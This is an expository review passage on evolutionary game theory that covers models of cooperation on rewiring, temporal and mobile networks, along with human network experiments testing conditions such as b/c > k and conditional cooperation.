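Pairs and groups also differ in finite populations without homophily. Tutić (2023), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, used a Moran process and found that, when selection is strong enough, full cooperation is certain if players meet in pairs and impossible if they meet in groups. An infinite population whose players meet in pairs would instead settle at a mix of the two strategies.

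*The volunteer's dilemma in finite populations* models players who can volunteer with any probability. Between two strategies, the one that volunteers less has the advantage. Populations of volunteers still appear in the long run, more often when the population is small or the benefit is large, but they disappear as population size approaches infinity.

*Homophily and the Evolution of Cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Stark, Peter and Tutić, 2023) simulates homophily in finite populations on networks whose links change over time. The thresholds in the table above assume an infinite population with no network, so they may not hold there.

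## Networks that change during play

In most of the models described so far, who meets whom stays the same throughout the game. But real partnerships can end because of how someone plays, as when a player drops a partner who defected, or for unrelated reasons such as a work timetable. Only the first kind of change depends on the players' strategies, so the two affect cooperation differently.

### Dropping defectors

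In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) simulated 1,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators and half as defectors, with an average of 30 ties each. Every player earns more from a cooperator than from a defector and so prefers cooperating partners. Two cooperators therefore never end their tie, but ties between a cooperator and a defector, or between two defectors, can change.

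- Between a cooperator and a defector, only the cooperator wants to leave. It succeeds with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δΔ)), where Δ is its payoff minus the defector's, and then links to a random neighbour of the defector instead.
- Between two defectors, both want to leave. One of them, more often the one who earns more, moves the tie to a random neighbour of the other.

Strategies spread by pairwise comparison with the same formula. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.005, a defector's payoff is initially about 30 higher than a cooperator's, so a cooperator's attempts to leave a defector succeed 46% of the time. When the cooperator compares payoffs with that defector instead, it switches to defection 54% of the time. The outcome depends on whether cooperators leave defectors faster than they copy them.

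The ratio W is the number of ties that come up for review each time a player reconsiders its strategy. At W = 0 the network was fixed and defectors won. Above a critical value of about 4, cooperators took over the whole population even at b/c = 2, the harshest prisoner's dilemma in the study. The population had 15,000 ties, so even at W = 4 a given tie came up for review only about once for every four times that a given player reconsidered its strategy.

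The critical W rose with the number of ties per player, because there were more ties to review, and fell when selection was weaker. All players began with the same number of ties, but the numbers became unequal, most of all near the critical W. There, the few surviving cooperators became hubs as other players moved ties from defectors to them. At higher W, more cooperators shared those ties, so the hubs were smaller.

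### When ties settle before strategies change

If ties change much faster than strategies, a short calculation gives the outcome. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) used a simpler rule that does not depend on the players' judgement.

1. Pick a tie at random.
2. End it with a probability that depends only on the two strategies: e_CC for two cooperators, e_CD for a cooperator and a defector, e_DD for two defectors.
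3. If the tie ends, one of the two players, chosen by a coin toss, links to a random new partner.

Let x be the share of cooperators. The numbers of the three kinds of tie settle in the proportions

x²/e_CC : 2x(1 − x)/e_CD : (1 − x)²/e_DD

The number of ties of each type is the number that random meeting would produce, divided by the chance that such a tie ends. Players add up their payoffs over all their ties, so the changing network has the same effect as a well-mixed population with a different payoff table.

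| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | (b − c)/e_CC | −c/e_CD |
| Defect | b/e_CD | 0 |

Full cooperation is stable if (b − c)/e_CC exceeds b/e_CD, or

e_CD/e_CC > b/(b − c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, ties between cooperators and defectors need to be only 1.5 times as likely to end as ties between cooperators. Defection remains stable too, because a lone cooperator still earns less than the defectors around it. The donation game has become a coordination game, with an invasion barrier at

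x* = c/[(b − c)(e_CD/e_CC − 1)]

| e_CD/e_CC | Share of cooperators needed (b = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | Cooperation cannot win |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 11 | 5% |

To see how ties sort players, suppose that half the population cooperates, players have six ties on average, and a tie ends with probability 0.2 if both partners cooperate and 0.6 otherwise.

| | Ties to cooperators | Ties to defectors | Total payoff | Payoff per tie |
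|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 6 | 2 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Defector | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 |

Cooperators meet cooperators 75% of the time and defectors meet them 50% of the time, so s = 0.25. New partners are drawn at random, but ties between cooperators last longer, so they accumulate.

Cooperators benefit both from assortment and from keeping more partners. When b/c = 3, an s of 0.25 is too low to satisfy sb > c, and defectors earn more per tie. Cooperators still earn more in total because they keep more partners. This second advantage would disappear if players averaged their payoffs over their ties.

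The calculation matched simulations when selection was strong and strategies changed slowly. Under weak selection, cooperators also did well somewhat beyond the predicted boundary. Wu and colleagues used a game in which two defectors earn something from each other, unlike in the donation game. In their game, cooperation also became easier when ties between defectors ended quickly, because defectors then lost some of that income. An earlier model by Jorge Pacheco and colleagues changed the payoff table in the same way but let the total number of ties vary.

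In the simulations of Santos and colleagues, cooperators never break ties with each other. In the fast limit, this would make the ratio e_CD/e_CC infinite and remove the barrier. Their simulations have a critical W because ties do not have time to settle. Experiments can measure how quickly people drop partners.

### Newcomers who inherit ties

Ties can also change because players come and go. In *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011), a newcomer arrives at each step, picks a role model, favouring higher earners, and copies its strategy. The newcomer links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q. A random player then leaves, and players do not cut ties in response to defection.

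For weak selection, a large population and rare strategy mutations, cooperators prevail when

b/c > (3 + 3ν + ν²)/(2ν + ν²), where ν = N(1 − q)

The probability p drops out of the formula. The result is the same as for players in shared sets when the number of sets is unlimited, because newcomers here inherit contacts much as players there inherit set memberships. With 100 players, the formula gives about 1.07 at q = 0.85 and 2.3 at q = 0.99. If newcomers copy nearly every link, the network becomes so dense that it behaves like a well-mixed population.

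The simulations used stronger selection, and in them the population alternated between cooperation and defection. With b/c = 3, p = 0.6 and q = 0.85, 100 players spent long periods as a dense network of cooperators. Occasionally a defector invaded, earned more than its neighbours and became the most popular role model. A defector with 50 cooperating neighbours earns 150 against a cooperator's 100, so at δ = 0.01 newcomers choose it about 1.6 times as often. Once defectors had taken over, nobody earned anything, so well-connected players were no longer more likely to be chosen as role models, and the network fragmented. A small cluster of cooperators then rebuilt it.

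The population's total payoff was highest near the values of q at which these takeovers were most frequent. At q = 0.6, takeovers were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.75, but cooperators lived in small separate groups and had few partners to help. The links that raise cooperators' payoffs also give a defector more to exploit.

Cavaliere and colleagues compare this with biofilms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in which mutants that make no adhesive spread until the film breaks up. That parallel is fairly close. Their comparison with financial crises is much looser, because banks have many other reasons to fail.

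### Ties that strengthen with cooperation

In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) used ties that vary in strength instead of ties that break. Each player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the strength of a tie quickly adjusts to the average of the two players' levels. Players shift their level towards those of others, especially others who earn more and those to whom they are strongly tied.

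The critical ratio in this model is b/c = 3. To see why, suppose everyone cooperates at level x and one player raises its level slightly. Per unit of increase and per partner, three things change.

- Its ties become stronger, which brings in extra help worth bx/2.
- It gives more on the ties it already had, which costs cx.
- The stronger ties also oblige it to give more, which costs cx/2.

The increase raises the player's payoff if bx/2 exceeds 3cx/2, or b > 3c. In a complete network with fixed ties, the first effect is missing, so a player never gains by raising their level.

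If the population starts as a mix of full cooperators and full defectors, cooperators earn more than defectors when their share exceeds c/(b − c), which is one-third for b = 4 and c = 1. Cooperators also have stronger ties and so more influence, which moves the mix away from its starting average even if payoffs have no effect on copying. A population that starts with half cooperators settles at a cooperation level of 0.61.

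Although the title calls these networks assortative, the assortment index in that starting mix is negative. Ties between defectors have strength zero, so defectors interact only with cooperators, while a third of cooperators' interactions are with defectors. This gives s = 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Cooperators benefit here from being popular, which also gave them more partners in the example above.

Without random changes of strategy, all players converge on one level of cooperation within the starting range. In simulations with small random changes, the population first converged and then drifted towards more cooperation, whereas on a complete network it drifted towards defection. Russell and colleagues proved that a stable long-run distribution exists, but their proof applies only when the variance of the random changes exceeds 4, and their main simulation used 0.01. Since levels only range from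 0 to 1, the proof covers randomness so strong that imitation hardly matters. The results for weaker randomness, where imitation does matter, rest on simulation.

### Contacts that follow a timetable

A temporal network is a sequence of snapshots, each showing which ties are active during one period. Adding the snapshots together gives the static network that most studies use. If the sequence doesn't depend on players' strategies, players can't escape from defectors, so any benefit to cooperation must come from another mechanism.

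Players in a changing network have fewer partners at a time than players in a static one. In *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation*, the static networks had 200 players with six neighbours on average, and each snapshot activated a random 30% of the ties, leaving an average of 1.8 partners. A single cooperator started in a random place, and players copied each other for a fixed number of rounds before the next snapshot began. For scale-free networks, the critical ratio was lower when the ties changed than on the original static networks.

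It was also lower than for temporal random regular networks, which reverses the ranking for static networks, where hubs hinder cooperation. *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*), by the same five researchers, reports this result and attributes it to fixation time, the time a lone cooperator takes to take over the network when it succeeds.

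A cooperator is less likely to take over a single scale-free snapshot than a regular one, but when it succeeds it does so faster, because strategies spread quickly through hubs. Speed does not help on a static network, where a slow takeover counts as much as a fast one. On a temporal network, the ties change after a limited number of rounds, often before a cooperator on a regular snapshot has finished building its cluster. A cooperator on a scale-free snapshot has finished by then.

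The advantage depends on sparse snapshots. When each snapshot activated 70% of the ties, the difference in speed shrank and random regular networks did better again. Longer snapshots also reduced the advantage, because a slow takeover then had time to finish.

Recorded contacts followed the same pattern. The researchers used data from a conference, a hospital ward, a group of students and an office, and compared each dataset with random regular snapshots that had the same number of ties. Cooperators did better on the real contacts when a snapshot covered 30 minutes or two hours, and worse when it covered six or 12 hours. Whether the unequal contacts among the 113 people at the conference helped or hindered cooperation therefore depends on the snapshot length, which the data do not determine.

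### The order of contacts

Meng, McAvoy and Li (2024), in *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, derived an exact condition for weak selection to favour cooperation on any sequence of network snapshots. Players copy along the static network of everyone they ever meet but play only with those who are currently active, and their payoffs are averaged. As on static networks, a cooperator must earn more than a player two steps away, but here each period is weighted by how likely the two players are to still have different strategies. This becomes less likely with time, so early contacts matter most.

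In scale-free networks that grow one player at a time, the earliest contacts involve the players who later become hubs. In a 20-player example, the critical ratio was just under 20 when contacts were played in the order they formed, markedly lower when that order was reversed, and in between for random orders. Cooperation does better when players with few ties interact first, which fits the earlier finding that hubs should change strategy slowly.

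Sorting recorded office contacts so that hubs came late also lowered the critical ratio. In a hospital, the same sorting turned a negative ratio positive, so a large enough benefit could favour cooperation where none could before. Meng and colleagues suggest arranging office meetings or hospital consultations in this way. A weakness of this suggestion is that their model starts the timetable when the first cooperator appears, and nobody who plans meetings knows when that will be.

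Tian, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting collective intelligence*, found more direct support for hubs under the opposite starting conditions. They simulated 400 players, half of them initially cooperators, with summed payoffs and S = 0, so that cooperators lose nothing to defectors. Temporal networks sustained more cooperation than the static scale-free network they came from. Cooperation was highest when the snapshots were built as branching stars, although these contained few triangles.

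The copying rule explains why. An example is a star with six leaves and T = 1.5, at the study's selection strength (δ = 2).

| Hub | Leaves | Hub's payoff | Odd leaf's payoff | Chance that the hub copies the odd leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Five cooperate, one defects | 5 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| Defects | Five defect, one cooperates | 1.5 | 0 | 0.8% |

Cooperating stars are about 50 times as hard to convert from within as defecting stars. When the network changes to a new snapshot, defecting stars break up and their members may join a cooperating star. This effect depends on large summed payoffs, so it may not carry over to the donation game, where a cooperating hub loses payoff to every defecting leaf.

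### Players who move

Movement also changes who meets whom, and players' movement can depend on strategy. *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (Erovenko and Broom, 2024) models a network of 50 places, each the home of one player. In each of ten rounds, players stay or move to a random neighbouring place, then play a public goods game with whoever is there. A cooperator gives up 0.04 of its payoff per round and creates 0.4, which the others in its group share. After the ten rounds, everyone goes home and a birth-death update follows.

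Players cannot see who is in neighbouring places, but they decide whether to stay based on who is with them. A player who stays half the time when alone stays 97% of the time with one cooperator and 3% of the time with one defector. Each move lowers the player's payoff by an amount between 0 and 0.9.

This is enough to reverse two results for fixed networks. Birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a fixed regular network, but it can here. Cooperators do best when every place is linked to every other, whereas fixed networks favour them when neighbours are few. The outcomes below assume that changes between cooperation and defection are rare, and "replace" means that a single mutant takes over more often than it would by chance.

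| Places linked as | Low moving cost | High moving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | Only cooperators can replace the others (0–0.2) | Neither can (0.3–0.9) |
| Ring | Only cooperators can (0–0.3) | Only defectors can (0.4–0.9) |
| Star | Both can (0–0.3) | Only defectors can (0.4–0.9) |

Cooperators who meet stay together until a defector arrives, then scatter. On a ring they have few places to move to, and on a star nearly everyone passes through the centre, where defectors find them.

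Pires, Erovenko and Broom (2023) repeated the comparison with six update rules in *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism, determine the evolution of cooperation* and found that the choice of rule seldom changed the outcome. In models where players moved regardless of who was in their group, only two of the six rules had allowed cooperation. Leaving uncooperative groups creates far more assortment than staying near relatives, so the update rule, which determines where offspring compete, matters less.

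Erovenko and Broom then tried four kinds of random network. With few links per place, the networks resembled the ring, the star or something in between. With more links, the outcome at every moving cost matched that of the complete network, even though the random networks were still far from complete.

| Network | Average degree from which outcomes match the complete network (degree 49) |
|---|---|
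| Random regular | 6 |
| Random | 9.8 |
| Scale-free | 10.6 |
| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 12 |

Places in these networks are typically about two steps apart, so cooperators who flee can regroup elsewhere. Topology therefore mattered only when places had few links.

Selection favoured the same strategy, but the takeover probabilities still differed a little. In a second version, where half the players cooperated at the start, a match usually required a higher degree, and scale-free networks never matched completely. All of these results come from populations of 50, in which a place with ten links connects directly to a fifth of the network. The simulations were too slow to test whether ten links would be enough among thousands of places.

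## Experiments with people on networks

Every model so far assumes a rule for how players change strategy, and the outcome depends heavily on that rule. In experiments, people decide for themselves. Participants usually sit at separate screens and play a social dilemma for money with a few anonymous neighbours. In each round they choose one action towards all their neighbours, then see what those neighbours did and sometimes what they earned. To isolate the effect of a network, researchers compare groups whose members keep the same neighbours with groups whose members get new ones every round.

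### Lattices and hubs

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 German students in groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice with edges that wrap around, so everyone had four neighbours. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. A defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who got nothing. This is a donation game with b/c = 3, plus a fixed €0.10 per encounter. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds, and ten got new ones each round. Cooperation started at about 70% in both treatments and declined similarly, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

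A larger lattice didn't increase cooperation either. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* describes an experiment with 169 engineering students in Madrid, each with eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, which analyses a similar lattice experiment, found that the lattice did not increase cooperation.

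Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether hubs increase cooperation, as they do in simulations on scale-free networks. They used 1,229 high-school students and the same payoffs, placing 625 students on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where each had between 2 and 16. On both networks, cooperation fell from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds and then slowly to about 30%. The distributions of individual cooperation rates on the two networks were also statistically indistinguishable.

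The students then played 59 more rounds with neighbours who changed each time, and cooperation was low from the start. That phase is a weak control because the same students had just watched cooperation decline for 51 rounds. The comparison between the two networks doesn't have this problem, but it tests only part of the hub theory. The largest hub had 16 neighbours, compared with around 200 in the simulations, and the students saw their neighbours' earnings per link rather than their total earnings. A successful hub therefore didn't look richer than anyone else, whereas the simulations depend on hubs with large total earnings.

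Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, varied clustering while giving every player five neighbours. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. In each round, 24 players received 10 points each and decided how much to contribute to a pot shared with their neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with a clustering of 1, to a random regular network with a clustering of 0.09. Over 23 games of ten rounds, contributions declined similarly on all five networks, with no significant difference between them in any round. With only three to eight games per network, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

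In further games, they replaced four of the 24 players with computer-controlled ones that always contributed either everything or nothing, without telling the participants. People next to a full contributor gave more, and people next to a non-contributor gave less. Linked neighbours behaved more alike, but this could raise or lower their contributions, so clustering made groups more uniform without making them more generous. When the four full contributors formed two adjacent pairs, people linked to two of them gave less than people linked to one, perhaps because free riding was more tempting. People two steps away gave no more than usual.

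### Testing b/c > k directly

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued that most earlier experiments had failed because their payoffs didn't satisfy b/c > k, the condition derived earlier for regular networks. They arranged people on rings and linked each person to one, two or three players on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. After each round, players saw their neighbours' choices and total earnings.

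In a laboratory at Yale, 109 students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation held steady on the fixed ring but declined when the researchers reshuffled positions every round. Online, 1,163 people played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, in nine treatments that covered every combination of b/c = 2, 4 or 6 with k = 2, 4 or 6.

Cooperation stabilised in the three treatments where b/c exceeded k and kept falling in the other six. In the last round, cooperation was higher where b/c exceeded k than where the two were equal, but treatments with b/c equal to k did no better than those with b/c below k. Cooperators clustered only when b/c exceeded k, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators except in those treatments. Reshuffling players' positions made cooperation decline even when b/c exceeded k.

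Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) challenged this result in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* They had 144 people in Brussels play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices with b/c = 5 and k = 4. The rule predicts that cooperation will be stable, but it fell from 50% to about 30%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators.

However, the condition b/c > k is for very large networks. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact death-birth formula given earlier gives a threshold of 7, so a ratio of 5 was too low. The table shows the results of applying the exact formula to the other experiments. For games other than donation games, it uses the equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio that Rand, Nowak and colleagues calculated.

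| Experiment | Players per network | k | b/c | Exact threshold | Cooperation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | No |
| Suri and Watts, connected networks | 24 | 5 | 2.7 | 7.9 | No |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | No |
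| Rand, Nowak and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| Rand, Nowak and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Rand, Nowak and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes |

The six online treatments in which cooperation declined also fall below the exact threshold. The only clear exception is the lattice of 625 students. Rand, Nowak and colleagues note that this experiment had only one group per network, and that the high-school students may have experimented more than the older participants in Rand and Nowak's own study. Experimenting matters because a player who defects for no apparent reason can break up a cluster of cooperators.

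The match between formula and behaviour doesn't show that people follow death-birth updating. If players compare their own payoff with their neighbours' before changing strategy, as in the imitation rule described earlier, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed k + 2 on a large network. In two of the three successful online treatments the ratio only equals k + 2, and small groups would need a still higher ratio.

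Rand, Nowak and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't involve imitation. When b/c exceeds k, a single cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating. With k = 4, c = 1 and b = 6, for example, cooperation costs 4 and one cooperating neighbour returns 6. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would produce the same threshold.

### How people decide

Traulsen and colleagues compared each of 5,760 decisions with the rule "copy the highest earner among your neighbours and yourself". About 62% of decisions fitted the rule at the start, rising to about 85% by round 25 according to their fitted curve. This is weak evidence of imitation, because defectors usually earned the most, so someone who ignored payoffs and always defected would also have fitted the rule most of the time.

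The remaining decisions look like the random mutations in evolutionary models, but they are far more frequent. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 28% of the time, although this estimate rests on only 45 cases. A simulation that combined imitation with random choices at the observed rate reproduced the decline in cooperation, with almost identical results whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed these data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and concluded that the way people update their strategies doesn't promote cooperation on networks.

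Calling these choices random may be misleading. Someone who cooperates among defectors may be trying to start mutual cooperation, and someone who defects among cooperators may be exploiting them. People also seem to explore less when cooperation is going well. In the online experiment of Rand, Nowak and colleagues, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was at or below k, but only 5.1% when it was higher. The team calculated that, with 5.1% mutation, cooperation requires b/c above 3.35 for k = 2 and above 4.99 for k = 4. Their successful treatments met these thresholds.

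People also respond to their neighbours differently from how the usual models assume. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that differences in earnings per link did not predict a student's next move. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected responded little to their neighbours and, if anything, cooperated less when more of them had cooperated. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

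When people respond to their neighbours' actions, the structure of the network can have no effect on the overall level of cooperation. Suppose that everyone cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.6f, where f is the share of their neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. On a regular network every player has the same number of neighbours, so the average of f equals the overall share of cooperators, x. The next round's share is 0.1 + 0.6x, which settles at 25% on a lattice, a ring or a random regular network. Clusters of cooperators may form, but they don't raise overall cooperation, because they change which players have cooperating neighbours without changing the average of f.

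The cancellation is only approximate when people also respond to their own last move or have different numbers of neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) therefore modelled a realistic mixture of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators. Cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as it did in a well-mixed population.

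Moody behaviour could come from learning based only on one's own earnings. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016), players tend to repeat an action that earned more than they had hoped for and to change one that earned less. When many neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns enough to keep cooperating, while a defector earns even more and keeps defecting. Population structure made no difference in this model either.

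People can also imitate when they have the information to do so. Grujić and Lenaerts showed neighbours' total earnings to 80 participants and only neighbours' actions to the other 64. Those who saw earnings tended to copy more successful neighbours, and did so more often when the difference in earnings was larger. This did not help cooperation, and defectors usually earned more. Showing earnings lowered the odds of cooperating by about 28%, but the significance of that figure is doubtful because the analysis treated each person's 50 decisions as independent. Participants' overall cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

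These findings suggest that imitation of successful players can coexist with conditional cooperation, and that the balance between them depends on what information people see. Experiments that hide neighbours' earnings, such as Suri and Watts's, cannot test models in which players copy whoever earns most.

### When people can choose their partners

On a fixed network, people can respond to a defector only by defecting against all their neighbours. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, let participants change their links. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, describe the design and analyse the data further. Groups of about 20 people on Mechanical Turk began with 20% of all possible links. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour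 100, so b/c was 2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, which gives five rounds on average. Participants did not see their neighbours' earnings.

The treatments differed in how many pairs of players came up for review after each round. In a reviewed pair, one randomly chosen player learned what the other had just done and could then break an existing link or create a new one.

| Pairs reviewed per round | Chance that a given pair comes up within four reviews | Cooperation |
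|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Declined |
| 10% | 34% | Declined |
| 30% | 76% | Stayed high |

People mostly broke links with defectors and formed links with cooperators, which made cooperation worthwhile. This agrees with the rewiring models in the previous section, in which cooperators win only if links change fast enough relative to strategies.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports online experiments with 1,529 people on 90 networks, in which cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. One possible reason is that when links change very often, a defector who loses a partner can quickly find another.

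Unlike the players in the rewiring models, people did not change strategy only by copying. Jordan and colleagues measured how a person's next choice depended on their neighbours' last one, and found that defection was more contagious than cooperation on fixed networks. The odds that a cooperator would switch to defection were about ten times higher when no neighbours cooperated than when all did, while the odds that a defector would switch to cooperation were only about twice as high when all neighbours cooperated as when none did.

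When 30% of pairs came up for review, defectors often switched to cooperation in the early rounds, whatever their neighbours did. From about the fifth round, once the network had settled, their choices again depended on their neighbours. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people cooperated early on to attract new partners. This requires foresight, which players who copy their neighbours don't have.

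### Homophily in the laboratory and the classroom

Most of these experiments assign positions at random, so they exclude homophily. Melamed, Sweitzer and colleagues studied it in *Homophily and Segregation in Cooperative Networks* (2020), using a large web-based experiment and a simulation model. Homophily increased cooperation even after they accounted for other known influences. It also affected whom people formed new ties with, which increased clustering and separated the groups.

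In *Social Identity in Network Formation*, Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024) gave participants identities that should have had nothing to do with cooperation. They divided 12 participants into two groups of six by which of two works by Bach they preferred, and each group then chatted online for ten minutes. The 12 played 25 rounds of a public goods game with their network neighbours. Networks that were too large or too small reduced earnings, so players had a reason to select partners. Both players had to agree to create a link, but either could end it.

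The researchers varied whether people were initially linked only to their own group or only to the other, and whether a given pair had a 30% or 80% chance of being able to change its relationship before each round. Participants preferred to invite members of their own group, though this preference weakened as the game went on. Networks that started segregated remained more segregated than the others throughout.

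More opportunities to change partners also led to more segregation. At the 80% rate, people tended to drop members of the other group. At the 30% rate, they tended to drop free riders from either group, possibly because they feared being stuck with them. A 30% rate sustained cooperation in the experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis.

Sorting by musical taste raises the assortment index only if taste comes to predict cooperation. This could happen if people treat their own group better, as earlier experiments have found they do. Dropping free riders, in contrast, sorts people directly by whether they cooperate.

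Data on real friendships give less support to the idea that people sort by how cooperative they are. Samu, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship*, studied 420 pupils, aged about ten, in 20 Italian classes. The pupils played a public goods game, a trust game, and a dictator game in which they could give some of their tokens to an anonymous classmate. They also rated their classmates as friends or not, both when they played and about six months later.

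Generous pupils did not receive more friendship nominations, and pupils did not choose friends for being similarly generous. However, pupils were more likely to say they disliked classmates who had given a different amount than they had in the dictator game. This could still produce some assortment if pupils avoid classmates they dislike, but the study did not measure who cooperated with whom in daily life.

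The rewards may also have distorted the measure of generosity. The third of each class with the most tokens received two cinema tickets, and the next third received one. A pupil who gave tokens to a classmate therefore helped a rival for the tickets, much as a cooperator in a small population helps its own competitor. The same pupils might be more generous when giving doesn't lower their rank.

### Short games and many generations

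Evolutionary models are usually used to find which strategy takes over in the long run. If everyone reconsiders once per round, a round corresponds roughly to a generation. When a neutral strategy takes over a well-mixed population of N, it takes N − 1 generations on average, which is 15 for a group of 16 and 624 for 625. Traulsen and colleagues' 25 rounds were therefore enough for a takeover in principle, but the 51 rounds that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran on their fixed networks were far too few.

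Even in small groups, exploration keeps any strategy from taking over permanently. If each of 16 defectors switches with probability 25%, the chance that all of them defect in the next round is only 1%. Experiments can therefore measure how the share of cooperators changes from a high starting point, but not fixation probabilities. Models with frequent mutation match these changes best. Traulsen and colleagues note that players respond to payoffs too strongly for weak-selection results to be applied with confidence.

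In the online experiment of Rand, Nowak and colleagues, the evidence that cooperation had stabilised covers seven rounds, and a slow decline could easily go unnoticed over so short a period. Their 50-round laboratory result is stronger evidence of stability, but it covers only one combination of b/c and k.

Requiring participants to take the same action towards all their neighbours matches the models but not everyday life. A participant with three cooperating neighbours and one defector must either reward the defector or punish the cooperators too. Outside the laboratory, people can usually refuse to help one person and still help the others. Fixed-network experiments with this rule therefore probably understate how well people can sustain cooperation by reciprocating.

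Participants also bring habits from outside the game. If conditional cooperation evolved or spread culturally in small, structured groups, an experiment in which the network makes no difference is weak evidence about whether networks mattered when the habit arose. Experiments are better evidence about how cooperation spreads among people now. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to humans and note that network structure may still matter for microbes, which cannot respond to the history of a game in the same way.
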